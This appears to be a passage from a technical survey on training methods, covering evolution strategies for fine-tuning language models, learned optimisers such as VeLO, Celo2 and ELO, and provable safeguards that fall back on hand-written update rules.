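### Progress when every copy scores worse

In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku run, the unperturbed model, called the parent, kept improving even though all its copies scored worse than it did. Luck in sampling cannot explain this, because every copy attempted the same 800 problems and always gave its most likely answer. The result suggests that ES does not work by finding better copies and moving towards them, since it should then stop improving when there are none.

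The researchers saw the same effect on Countdown, with OLMo 2 7B, a language model from a different family, and with a randomly initialised digit classifier trained with 16 copies. The effect was weaker with smaller batches of problems, where noisier scores let more copies come out ahead by chance.

Updates are much shorter than perturbations, which explains most of this. Each copy lies about 84 units from the parent, while an update moves the parent only about 7.6 units, or 11 times less. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the parent loses only about 1/120 as much as the average copy. If the copies score 12 percentage points below the parent on average, curvature lowers the parent's score by about 0.1 points per update, and the parent improves if movement along the gradient raises its score by more than that.

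The quadratic model of Dailey and colleagues also predicts how far below the parent the copies will be. At the best value of σ, the average copy scores

(√r₂ / 2) · √(1 − ρ²)

standard deviations below the parent. With a small ρ and an r₂ of 100, that is about 5. The best of 30 copies typically scores about 2 standard deviations above the average copy, so once r₂ exceeds about 16, the parent will usually beat all of them. A population in which every copy is worse can therefore be a sign that σ is well chosen.

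This complicates the idea that curvature has a low effective rank, r₂. In the same model, if the copies score G standard deviations below the parent at any σ, r₂ must be at least 2G². The Sudoku copies scored several standard deviations below the parent, and a gap of three requires an r₂ of at least 18. That is tiny compared with 7 billion parameters, but it is only a lower limit. Finding the actual value would require knowing how much of the spread in scores comes from curvature.

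Dailey and colleagues then tested whether using only the best copy would work as well as combining them. In a separate run, they moved the parent at each update by the best of 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal ES update. The parent improved, but clearly less than with ordinary ES. A simple calculation suggests why. For a linear score, the best of 30 perturbations has a component of about 2.0 along the gradient and a total length of √d. A weighted average of all 30, stretched to the same length, has a component of about √30, or 5.5, which gives about 2.7 times as much useful movement for the same amount of sideways movement.

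To find out how many copies are needed, they computed 30 independent updates for each of several population sizes N at several points in the Sudoku run, and measured the average improvement. It rose with N and levelled off at around 30, although the updates kept getting shorter. The formula for the improvement predicts this when α is fixed, because the useful term does not depend on N and the harmful term shrinks as 1/N. Suppose the useful term is worth 1 point and the harmful term at N = 30 is 0.1 points. The net gain is then −0.5 points at N = 2, 0.7 at N = 10, 0.9 at N = 30 and 0.99 at N = 300.

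The figure of 30 is specific to this task and learning rate. It is roughly the population at which sideways movement does little harm. If engineers also adjust α to its best value, the model predicts that the gain per update keeps growing in proportion to N. Larger populations could then be worthwhile, especially for anyone with enough processors to score the copies in parallel.

### Training for too long

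Even when moving a model's weights in most directions barely changes its score, the harm from random movement adds up. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 100 school mathematics problems and tracked its score on those same problems. The score rose quickly, peaked and then declined. The peak and the depth of the decline depended on the population size, and GRPO runs showed a similar but noisier pattern. Overfitting cannot explain the decline, because the score fell on the training problems themselves.

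During gradient-free training, the total score can rise at first and fall later. One explanation uses a quadratic model that treats each direction separately. In a direction with curvature λ, each update with step size α multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − αλ and adds random noise. Strongly curved directions improve fast and then have little left to gain. In weakly curved directions, noise accumulates for a long time before the pull towards the peak balances it, which can lower the total score once the early gains have slowed.

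In this model, if each update adds noise with variance v, the variance in a direction with curvature λ eventually settles at v/(αλ(2 − αλ)). Multiplying by λ/2 gives the resulting loss in score, which for small αλ is about v/(4α) and does not depend on the curvature. Noise in a direction that is 20 times flatter eventually lowers the score by about the same amount, but takes about 20 times as long to do so.

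Liang and colleagues simulated 16 directions with curvature 1 and 112 with curvature 0.05. The 112 low-curvature directions contribute only about a quarter of tr(H), and so about a quarter of the loss added by sideways movement in any one step. In the long run, with small steps, they contribute about seven-eighths of the added loss. The long-run total then depends on how many directions have any curvature at all, and that number may well grow with the number of parameters. Low curvature may delay the dimension penalty beyond the length of a typical training run, but in this model it does not remove it.

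The obvious precaution is to stop training near the peak. Liang and colleagues also suggest larger populations, steps that shrink as progress slows, and a smaller σ, since the noise in their model grows with σ. Reducing σ may not help in the version that standardises scores, because the update's length there hardly depends on σ. Lowering α limits the drift more reliably in that version.

### Training from scratch

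All the language models trained with a population of 30 copies had already been pretrained. Gan and Isola found many good solutions for different tasks close to a pretrained model's weights, and suggest that pretraining leaves the model in a broad basin where changing the weights does little damage. Without pretraining, the population has to be much larger.

The best evidence that evolution strategies (ES) can pretrain a language model comes from EGGROLL, which builds its perturbations from thin random matrices. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a model from scratch with populations from 2 to 1,048,576 and a fixed batch of 16 pieces of text. The model was a recurrent network that computes entirely in 8-bit integers, which makes it awkward to train by backpropagation. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by plain gradient descent.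 The two models also differ in architecture and number format, so the comparison does not show that ES is the better way to pretrain. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs large populations and that methods with two evaluations per update, such as MeZO, are unsuitable for it.

A population of a million is about 35,000 times the size of the one Qiu and colleagues used. It was feasible because thin perturbations let a processor evaluate many copies of the model together, at up to 91% of the speed of just running the model. This makes training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times as fast as with standard ES.

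Training from a random start does not always require a large population. The digit classifier needed only 16 copies, but it had 60,000 parameters and an easy task. Fine-tuning plausibly needs a smaller population than pretraining because it mostly adjusts abilities the model already has, while pretraining has to find useful values in a very large number of directions at once.

### Scores that tie

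ES learns from differences between copies' scores, so it learns nothing when the copies score the same. Ties are often a problem when each answer counts only as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and ES tests two copies on a single problem. If their answers are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so ES learns nothing from 82% of these tests. Ties are even more common when the copies are similar, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Testing each copy on a larger batch of problems makes ties rarer.

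In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han set out to explain why fine-tuning works with N = 1 when the score is cross-entropy, a smooth measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct text, but often seems to need N ≈ 30 when the score is right or wrong. They derive a formula for the probability of a tie from the model's accuracy, the batch size and the correlation between the two copies' results. They tested the formula on Qwen 2.5 models doing school mathematics, without training them, and its predictions were off by 0.02 on average across 12 settings.

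Ties were only part of the explanation. For models that were already fairly capable, the formula implied that a small population would usually produce some difference in scores to learn from. Standardisation was the bigger problem. With N = 2, it always turns two different scores into +1 and −1, so the model takes a full-length step however weak the evidence. When Cho and Han switched standardisation off, training with N = 2 improved the model on both school mathematics and a question-classification task, whereas with standardisation the model got worse or collapsed. They do not claim that N = 2 is always enough, but their result suggests that some apparent limits on population size come from how researchers process the scores.

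Ties are harder to avoid when the model almost always fails. If it solves one problem in a thousand, about 90% of copies will score zero on a batch of 100 problems. Larger batches and partial credit both make ties less common, but partial credit changes the objective and may reward something the designers did not want.

### Choosing the size and shape of the perturbations

The perturbations must also be small enough for differences between the copies to reflect the gradient. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, the best of 30 copies beat the original at every model size only when σ was sufficiently small. Researchers still have to find a small enough σ for each model by trial and error. The σ theorem of Sarkar and colleagues does not directly give this value, because it assumes that the length of the parameter vector does not grow with d. Qiu and colleagues used σ = 0.001 for every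 Countdown model from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The length of a perturbation grew from about 22 to 89 over that range, and ES still worked on the largest model.

A single σ for all parameters is unlikely to be ideal. If ES perturbs each direction i with its own scale sᵢ, how much sideways movement raises the loss depends on a weighted sum of curvatures, Σᵢ sᵢ²λᵢ. Smaller perturbations in the directions with the highest curvature reduce both this sum and the risk of overshooting. In the model with a curvature of 100 in one direction and a curvature of 1 in each of a thousand others, perturbing the first direction a tenth as strongly raises the safe learning rate for N = 30 from about 1/140 to 1/34. Progress in the other thousand directions is then about four times as fast.

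The curvatures are not known in advance, so Seung, Lee and Ko (2026), in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-tuning*, estimate them during training, using a compact approximation for each block of parameters, and shape the perturbations to match. They report higher accuracy and faster convergence than earlier gradient-free methods, with up to 27.3% less memory than a version of MeZO that uses Adam. Wang, Chen and Tang, in *CurvZO*, use curvature to choose a small subset of parameters to perturb. This avoids sideways movement in the other parameters but also prevents progress in them. Choosing the subset is hard because each evaluation returns only one number for the whole model. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, train all the parameters and combine ES with a technique that favours flat regions of the score, to improve results on new problems.

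*Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* describes a learned optimiser for gradient-free fine-tuning, in which an outer loop learns the perturbation scales so that engineers don't have to set them by hand. Scales learned on a few tasks could work for many others if the directions in which the loss is steep depend mostly on the model's pretraining. If those directions depend on the task, engineers would have to learn new scales each time, and much of the saving would disappear.

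## Do learned optimisers work on tasks and model sizes they were not trained on?

Learned optimisers often work on tasks very unlike those they were trained on, but engineers usually have to set part of the update rule by hand, most often the step size. The most ambitious attempt to do without such help was VeLO, which Google researchers released in 2022. It did very well on small models but was unreliable on large models, very long runs and reinforcement learning. Learned optimisers from 2026 take hours to train, whereas VeLO took thousands of chip-months. Some of them stay stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the hand-written optimiser Muon still did better at that size.

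### How VeLO works

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) split the optimiser into two networks. A model's parameters are grouped into tensors, such as the weight matrix of one layer. For each tensor, an LSTM with 512 units receives summary statistics of the parameters and gradients, the current training loss and the fraction of the run completed. The LSTM outputs weights for a second, tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the update for each parameter in the tensor. A billion-parameter model may have only a few hundred tensors, so the large network adds little overhead. Each LSTM also receives a signal pooled from all the others, which lets the updates of different layers depend on one another.

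The training tasks included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. The researchers varied these tasks by changing how the weights were represented or lowering the numerical precision. They estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies and ran every inner training run to completion, which avoids short-horizon bias. They scored the optimiser by the training loss at the last step.

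Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so the researchers rescaled each task's gradient estimate to length one before averaging. This keeps a few tasks from dominating, but the outer loop no longer follows the gradient of the average loss. The outer training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 chips for about four weeks.

Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO, without any tuning, on 83 small tasks similar to the practice tasks. VeLO was faster on all 83 than Adam with the best of 15 learning rates. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. A single VeLO run also beat a stronger baseline on more than 85% of the tasks. That baseline was a variant of Adam tuned with 1,000 trials per task, in a search that also covered weight decay and a decaying learning rate. All these comparisons use training loss, the same quantity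 the outer loop had minimised.

The researchers also tested VeLO on six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. It matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of them and did worse on the sixth, a graph network.

### A rule fitted to a finish line

VeLO has no learning rate to set, but engineers must enter the planned number of steps. The outer loop scored only the final loss, so it did not select for rules that keep the loss low along the way. During a run, the loss may level off or rise for a while, then drop steeply just before the planned end. The step sizes grow early in the run and shrink later, although nobody programmed this schedule.

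The two-parameter example from the discussion of short-horizon bias shows why the planned length matters. Suppose a rule uses a learning rate of 0.2 until 100 steps before the planned end, then 0.02. In a run planned for 1,000 steps, the final loss is about 0.019. If the engineer stops that run after 750 steps, the loss is 0.080, whereas a run planned for 750 steps would have reached 0.042. Planning too short a run also leads to a higher loss. If the run planned for 750 steps continues to 1,000 at the low rate, it ends at 0.037, about twice the loss of the run planned for 1,000.

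Metz and colleagues split training runs in two on 620 tasks and tested four ways to continue past the planned end. Letting the step count run past that end did worst in 52% of cases. Restarting the optimiser and keeping only the model's parameters often caused a large spike in the loss. Keeping the optimiser's state and raising the planned total to the new length did best in 49% of cases, but a single uninterrupted run still beat this method 54% of the time.

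The loss also spikes when VeLO takes over a model that another optimiser has partly trained. VeLO's outer training did not cover this case, because every inner run began from random parameters. This is a serious limitation for fine-tuning, which always starts from a trained model.

Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads, entering either the full number of steps or 75% of it. The results depended so much on this choice that the researchers call the step count a critical hyperparameter that needs tuning for each problem. VeLO did not consistently find better solutions than other optimisers, and did not generally lower the training loss faster. Rezk and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on VeLO's generality and on whether training it was worth the investment.

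VeLO needs a step count, but so does Adam with a decaying learning rate, and engineers often know how long they intend to train. The requirement still matters because VeLO's main selling point was that it needed no tuning. The missing speed-up is a more serious problem.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each group measured speed. An optimiser that makes much of its progress late in training does well when researchers compare losses at the planned end, and less well when they time how soon the loss first reaches a target. The groups also used different tasks. The large speed-ups came from small models that resembled the practice tasks, so they could be real and still not extend to the larger MLCommons workloads.

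### Larger models and longer runs

VeLO's designers reported that it matched a heavily tuned Adam on smaller vision transformers, but fell behind at about 300 million parameters and clearly underperformed at 650 million. Only a few of the tasks VeLO was trained on used models with at least 25 million parameters.

When VeLO trained a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged. The parameters and activations kept growing until they were too large for the computer to represent precisely. Metz and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, but this gave engineers a new setting to tune. On a model with 8 billion parameters, training was unstable even with weight decay, and VeLO made less progress per step than Adafactor, an untuned hand-written optimiser that used only a quarter as much data per step.

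Run length caused a separate problem. The researchers first trained VeLO on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on runs of up to 200,000. They later used it to train a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals. VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than a tuned Adam did in 184,000, and it kept a large advantage in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than in shorter runs. The model and data were the same throughout, so run length must have caused the decline.

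### Fixing the scale of the step

In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (2025), Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues tried to train a versatile optimiser with less compute. Their optimiser, Celo, took 24 GPU-hours to train and learned both an update rule and a schedule of step sizes. In their 2026 paper on its successor, Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues attribute Celo's failure on large tasks to the learned schedule.

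Celo2 lets the engineer set the step size and removes differences of scale from the rest of the rule. It divides each kind of input to the small network, such as the gradients, by its root mean square (RMS) over the tensor, a measure of typical size. Gradients of 0.003 and 0.004 then become 0.85 and 1.13, as do gradients of 3 and 4. Without this division, a large model could produce inputs far outside the range used in outer training, and the network's outputs for them would be unpredictable.

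Earlier rules normalised their inputs. Celo2 also divides the network's output by its RMS, so the typical size of a step is always the learning rate the engineer chose. VeLO had to learn these sizes, which differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors. A small error in a learned step size can have a large effect over tens of thousands of steps.

Moudgil and colleagues removed or changed parts of the recipe, using a simplified version of Celo2. They then trained a 30-million-parameter language model with each resulting rule, choosing the best learning rate each time.

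| Version of the rule | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 3.812 |
| Network also learns the size of each step | 3.900 |
| No output normalisation | 3.961 |
| Output normalisation added only after outer training | 3.992 |
| No random rescaling of the practice tasks | 4.417 |

Normalising the output helped only if the outer loop had trained the rule with normalisation. The largest effect came from random rescaling, which multiplies the parameters of the practice networks by random factors so that the rule trains on gradients of many sizes. Capping large steps instead of normalising them gave a loss of 4.084, worse than leaving the output unchanged.

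Even with normalisation, a step that is safe for a narrow network can be too large for a wide one. Consider a layer with n inputs, each about one in size. If an update changes each weight by η, with the same sign as that weight's input, the layer's output changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, the output changes by about 0.03 for a layer with 32 inputs, the width of the practice networks that Huang and colleagues used, and by about 2, or 64 times as much, for a layer with 2,048 inputs.

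The remedy is to shrink the step in hidden layers in proportion to their width. This is part of a scheme called μP (maximal update parametrisation), which also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer. With these changes, a step size that suits the narrow practice networks has roughly the same effect on the outputs of wide ones. Thérien and colleagues applied μP to learned optimisers in *μLO* (2024).

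Celo2's best learning rate fell 23-fold between the 30-million and 1.3-billion-parameter language models. Width can explain only part of this drop, because it grew only 5.3-fold, from 384 to 2,048. The larger model also has four times as many layers, more training data and a different batch size. The researchers tried only seven learning rates, each about twice the one before, so the factor of 23 is rough.

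### How much of Celo2 is learned?

The full version of Celo2 also borrows orthogonalisation from Muon, a hand-written optimiser introduced in 2024. An update to a weight matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with its own strength. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, the first direction dominates. Orthogonalising the update makes the strengths nearly equal, so the weaker directions count about as much as the strongest.

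Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million parameters. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in orthogonalising the output of its learned network instead of a running average of the gradients, so comparing the two is a good test of the learned part. This version had the lower loss for most of the run, but it finished at 3.3559 to Muon's 3.3564, a difference that could easily be chance. With its default scaling, Celo2 ended slightly behind Muon, at 3.3679.

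A simplified version of the learned network, without the borrowed orthogonalisation step or any help from Adam, remained stable on the 124-million-parameter model. Adding orthogonalisation and using Adam for some parameters each improved the result further. An engineer could therefore expect a learned rule to be stable on a new model, but Muon might offer most of the same advantage over Adam.

Celo2 also did well on long runs. On ImageNet it trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest practice run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps VeLO took. The overhead was moderate. The full version made training about 1.3 times slower than with Adam, mostly because of orthogonalisation, and used more memory.

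Huang and colleagues also got good results with Celo2, but Eugene Belilovsky co-wrote both papers, so their tests are not independent.

### Practising the later parts of a run

Huang and colleagues changed the outer training instead of the rule. Normally each inner run starts from random parameters, so the outer training repeatedly covers the first few hundred steps but rarely covers later ones. Their method, efficient long-horizon learning (ELO), saves the state with the lowest loss from each inner run, after which training stalled or diverged. The next inner run starts from that state with probability 0.8, and otherwise from random parameters.

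Since four out of five runs continue an earlier one, a chain contains five runs on average. Each run lasts between 100 and 2,000 steps, so outer training regularly covers several thousand steps without starting each time from the beginning. The latest step that outer training reached was 5,153 with a restart probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with a restart probability of 0.9.

Restarting from difficult states made outer training unstable, because early on the rule could not yet handle them. ELO therefore begins by training the rule to imitate a hand-written optimiser, the expert. At first the expert makes all the updates to the model, and the outer loop scores the learned rule by how closely its proposed updates match the expert's in direction and length. The learned rule then gradually takes over the updates, while the outer loop's objective shifts from imitation to the task loss. By the end,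 the outer loop minimises only the task loss, so the rule can improve on the expert.

The effect was largest on a simple design from 2022, which Huang and colleagues call small_fc. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 50,000 steps, averaged over three runs, for a vision transformer and ResNet-50, an older type of image model.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
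| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

All four learned rules had the same simple practice tasks, and better outer training was enough to fix small_fc's failure on the vision transformer. Neither the design of small_fc nor the simplicity of the tasks therefore made that failure unavoidable. With ELO, outer training on a single H100 GPU took 4 hours 23 minutes for small_fc and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2.

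On language models, Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it clearly improved on ordinary Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules transfer less well to other model sizes than strong hand-written optimisers do.

The choice of ELO's settings may have contributed to this pattern. The expert was picked by its results on the 30-million-parameter model and the restart probability by results on the 124-million-parameter model, the same two models on which ELO beat Muon. The largest model was not used for either choice, so it is the best test of whether the advantage extends to a new task.

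The choice of test can also change which restart probability looks best. On a small image classifier trained for 10,000 steps, a probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but larger values did better on the 124-million-parameter language model, which trained for about 19,000 steps.

### From 160 steps to 100,000

The learned optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* worked on runs more than 600 times as long as the runs it was trained on. It stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time. The first slot holds the latest gradient, the next holds an average of up to two older ones, then four, eight and so on, so six slots cover 63 steps and 17 cover 131,071.

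A network with about 37,000 meta-parameters sets the weight of each average separately for each group of up to 256 parameters in the model, along with an overall scale for the group's step. Every update can therefore only be a weighted sum of gradients the model has produced, which probably helps the rule stay stable on unfamiliar tasks. A longer run only adds more averages of the same kind, so it needs no new meta-parameters.

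The researchers trained the rule for 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each. They then used it on BERT-Tiny, a small language model that fills in missing words. After 100,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.463 with the rule and 3.810 with Adam. On GPT-Tiny, which predicts the next word, the losses after 50,000 steps were 4.250 with the rule and 4.268 with Adam. In both runs that used the rule, Adam still updated the embeddings and the output layer.

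The rule's advantage over Adam on BERT-Tiny depended on long memory. When the researchers limited the rule's history to 63 steps, the model's loss rose to 3.824, slightly worse than with Adam. Training still didn't diverge, so the rule's stability did not depend on long memory.

The comparison is less demanding than those for Celo2 and ELO, because Adam and the other baselines used their default settings on every task. This fairly tests what an engineer gets without tuning, but it does not show that the learned rule beats a tuned Adam. On one image task, training a vision transformer on small photographs, the simpler method of gradient descent with momentum reached 32.5% test accuracy at the point of lowest validation loss, compared with 31.1% for the learned rule and 27.6% for Adam.

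The extra computation also cancels some of the benefit. When the rule updates all the parameters of GPT-Tiny, each step takes about 2.3 times as long as with Adam, so Adam could take roughly 117,000 steps in the time the rule needs for 50,000. The rule's 0.4% reduction in loss would probably disappear if both had the same training time. On BERT-Tiny, the steps took only 14% longer and the advantage was much larger. Judging from the memory Adam needs for them, both models have only a few million parameters, so the results are good evidence about run length but weak evidence about large models.

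### Noisy and shifting gradients in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions, and its gradients are usually much noisier than those of an image classifier. Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is 1 and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 10. A running average of the estimates with β = 0.9 reduces the noise to about 2.3, so the average still has the wrong sign about a third of the time. With β = 0.999, the noise falls to 0.22, but the gradients in the average are about 1,000 steps old.

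Old gradients are a problem in reinforcement learning because the agent's data change as it learns. An agent that has just learned to stand up meets new situations, and gradients from when it was lying down may point the wrong way. A learned rule has to balance reducing noise against relying on old gradients, and the best balance for image classification may be a poor one for reinforcement learning. A falling loss means progress for a classifier, but many reinforcement learning methods use a loss that need not fall as the agent improves. This can cause errors in a rule that uses the loss as an input, as VeLO does.

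Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot, although none of the tasks VeLO was trained on involved reinforcement learning. With gradients from PPO, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam. With gradients estimated by ES, it learned only to stand still.

Celo2 was also not trained on reinforcement learning, but it did about as well as a tuned AdamW on three Atari games, over five random seeds. VeLO stagnated at much lower scores. Moudgil and colleagues again chose Celo2's learning rate separately for each game and lowered it steadily during training. A direction rule learned from image classification therefore seems good enough for these games when a person sets the step size. The agents' networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

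Another approach is to train the rule on reinforcement learning from the start. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, including evolving a neural network. The language model they used to write training code needed a good existing algorithm to start from, which suggests hand-designed knowledge is useful here too.

Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach furthest in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). Their rule sets the targets towards which the agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions, while an ordinary optimiser still makes the parameter updates. They trained the rule on agents playing 57 Atari games. It beat existing rules on those games and also did better than leading methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had not been trained on. A version trained on a wider range of environments did better still. This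 is strong evidence of transfer between games, but we cannot infer from it how such a rule would do on a task as different as training a language model to reason.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

It is hard to attribute small_fc's failures to a single cause. In ImageNet runs of the same length on the same images, it finished about 10 percentage points behind AdamW on ResNet-50 and 42 points behind on the vision transformer. Neither run length alone nor the type of task can explain that difference. Yet ELO, which was designed for long runs, closed most of the gap on ResNet-50 and all of it on the vision transformer. ELO's imitation of an expert may have helped as much as its longer practice, since imitation without restarts brought a large improvement in a separate test on a language model.

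The effect of width is also hard to isolate because the larger models in these experiments are usually deeper as well as wider, and often train on more data. A test of width alone would keep the depth, data and number of steps fixed. If the best learning rate then fell in proportion to the width, width-aware scaling would probably solve the problem.

Noise does not always make a task harder for a learned optimiser. On the 100-million-parameter language model, VeLO with weight decay beat a tuned Adafactor when small batches made the gradients noisy, but lost when very large batches made them much cleaner. VeLO's failures in reinforcement learning could come from noise, changing data, an unhelpful loss or badly chosen step sizes. Celo2's results on Atari make step sizes a plausible cause. Researchers could check this by keeping the directions of VeLO's updates and setting their size by hand.

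## Can convergence to the written objective be guaranteed?

Researchers can prove that some learned optimisers converge, usually by tying the learned rule to a hand-written one that already has a proof. These proofs offer little assurance for training a large model, because some apply only to much simpler problems and others describe only what happens after an unlimited number of steps. The proofs also take the written objective as given, so an optimiser can provably converge on that objective and still miss the intended one.

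A guarantee has to specify which inner problems it covers, what kind of point the run reaches, and which loss it uses. The kind of point matters because a theorem that guarantees only a gradient of zero doesn't guarantee that the run reaches the lowest point. The loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², from the earlier example with momentum, has a gradient of zero at the bottom of the shallow valley (w = 0), at the top of the hill between the valleys (w = 1.68) and at the lowest point overall (w = 3.57).

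### Falling back on a hand-written rule

One way to get a guarantee is to run a hand-written rule beside the learned one and switch to it when the learned rule fails a test of progress. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, designed such a safeguard for convex problems. Write T(θ) for the point that the hand-written rule, the fallback, would reach from θ in one step. If the fallback is gradient descent, the distance ‖θ − T(θ)‖ is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, so on a convex problem it is zero only at a solution. Each iteration has four steps:

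1. The learned rule proposes a new point y.
2. The safeguard tests whether ‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ cμ, where c is a constant below 1 and μ is a reference value from earlier in the run.
3. If y passes, the run moves to y. If not, it moves to T(θ).
4. If the new point meets the same threshold, μ shrinks, for example by 10%.

The test allows temporary setbacks. Suppose c = 0.99 and μ = 1, and the learned rule proposes a point with a distance of 0.5. The point passes and μ falls to 0.9. A second point with a distance of 0.8 also passes, although it is worse than the first.

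The proof has two cases. If only finitely many proposals pass, the fallback eventually makes every step, and it converges from any starting point. If infinitely many pass, μ shrinks to zero, so the accepted points get arbitrarily close to a solution. The fallback steps in between cannot undo this, because on a convex problem they never move the run further from a solution. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the learned rule, which could even propose random points.

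Heaton and colleagues tested the safeguard on problems such as reconstructing a signal from a few noisy measurements. On data similar to the training data, the learned rules reduced the computation by several orders of magnitude. On different data, some diverged without the safeguard but converged with it. In one of these tests, the safeguard activated at only three steps.

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a gradient step can move the model away from the nearest good solution, and the second case of the proof fails. Random batches also interfere with the test, because the gradient on a batch is usually not zero even at a minimum. The measured distance therefore stops shrinking while μ continues to fall, and the safeguard eventually rejects nearly every learned update. Heaton and colleagues left a version for random data to future work.

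Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, compare losses instead. If y is the learned rule's proposal and z is the point that gradient descent would reach, the guard accepts y only if

ℓ(y) < ℓ(z)

The proof again carries over from the fallback. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. A gradient step with learning rate η ≤ 1/L then lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖g‖², where g is the gradient. An accepted proposal has a lower loss than z, so it lowers the loss by at least as much. Adding up these reductions over the run gives

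(η/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖² ≤ ℓ(θ₀) − (lowest possible loss)

The right-hand side is finite, so the gradient must shrink to zero. Vítků and colleagues prove convergence to the minimum for strongly convex losses. They also state that the method reaches a local minimum on non-convex losses, but this argument only shows that the gradient shrinks to zero, which can also happen at a saddle point.

The theorem requires the guard to compare losses on the whole training set, but in their experiments Vítků and colleagues let the learned rule and gradient descent each take 10 steps from the same point and compared the results on 10 new batches. The learned rule, an LSTM trained on a small digit classifier, diverged on convolutional networks, a common type of image model. The guarded version switched to gradient descent almost immediately and trained normally. On a two-dimensional puzzle with interleaved spirals,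 the guarded version eventually did better than either rule alone.

Late in some runs, however, the guard began to accept harmful proposals. The two losses were so close that noise from the 10 batches could reverse their order. The runs became stable when the researchers raised both the number of steps in the comparison and the number of test batches to thousands. Using 200 times as many batches reduces the noise only 14-fold, so the check needs much more computation when the differences are small. Because the researchers changed both at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from less noise.

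The length of the comparison matters because a guard that compares losses after a few steps has its own short-horizon bias. In the two-parameter example used earlier, a learning rate of 0.2 is far better than 0.01 over 1,000 steps, but a guard with 0.01 as its fallback would still reject 0.2 unless it ran both for about 30 steps. Vítků and colleagues chose 10 steps partly because their learned rule raises the loss considerably before lowering it.

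The check would add a lot of computation to the training of a large model. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, each step of ordinary training takes the equivalent of three forward passes. The guard trains two copies of the model and scores both on as many batches as it trained them on, which raises the total to about eight. A learned rule would then have to reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 2.7 to match the compute used by ordinary training.

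VeLO has protections that need less computation but come with no proof of convergence. Metz and colleagues released a version with "guard rails" for very long runs, where VeLO had done badly. If an engineer plans more than 150,000 steps, the software combines several batches into each update to keep the number of updates below that limit. It also has optional weight decay. These measures keep VeLO close to conditions in which it worked before, but they do not detect whether a run is going wrong.

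### Rules that are stable by construction

Instead of checking each step, designers can restrict the learned rule so that it cannot diverge on a certain class of problems. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, start with a quadratic loss whose minimum shifts randomly from batch to batch. Their update adds a learned matrix P to ordinary gradient descent with learning rate α:

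θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (αI + P) gₜ

On average, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the matrix A = I − (αI + P)H, where H is the Hessian. As with plain gradient descent, the run diverges if any eigenvalue of A is above one in size. When P is symmetric, no eigenvalue exceeds one as long as

−α ≤ λ_min(P) and λ_max(P) ≤ 2/λ_max(H) − α

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

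In one dimension with H = 1, a learned rule with P = −0.05 moves slightly uphill. Without the hand-written term, it multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1.05 at every step, or by about 10²¹ over 1,000 steps. Setting α = 0.1 changes the factor to 0.95, so the run converges, but it also lowers the upper limit on P from 2 to 1.9.

With random batches, stability keeps the average loss bounded but does not bring it to its minimum, because noise from the batches keeps moving the parameters. Stability also helps the outer loop, because an unstable rule makes the meta-gradients explode. In the quadratic experiments, a well-chosen α led to a near-optimal rule in under 1,000 outer updates, while poor choices took up to 100 times as many updates or failed.

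Harrison and colleagues then modified the 197-parameter optimiser from 2022 that Huang and colleagues call small_fc. They added a hand-written term based on Adam and a related method, with a learned scale. They also divided the learned output by a running estimate of the gradient's size and applied strong weight decay to the meta-parameters to keep that output small. The new optimiser, STAR, has only six more parameters than the original.

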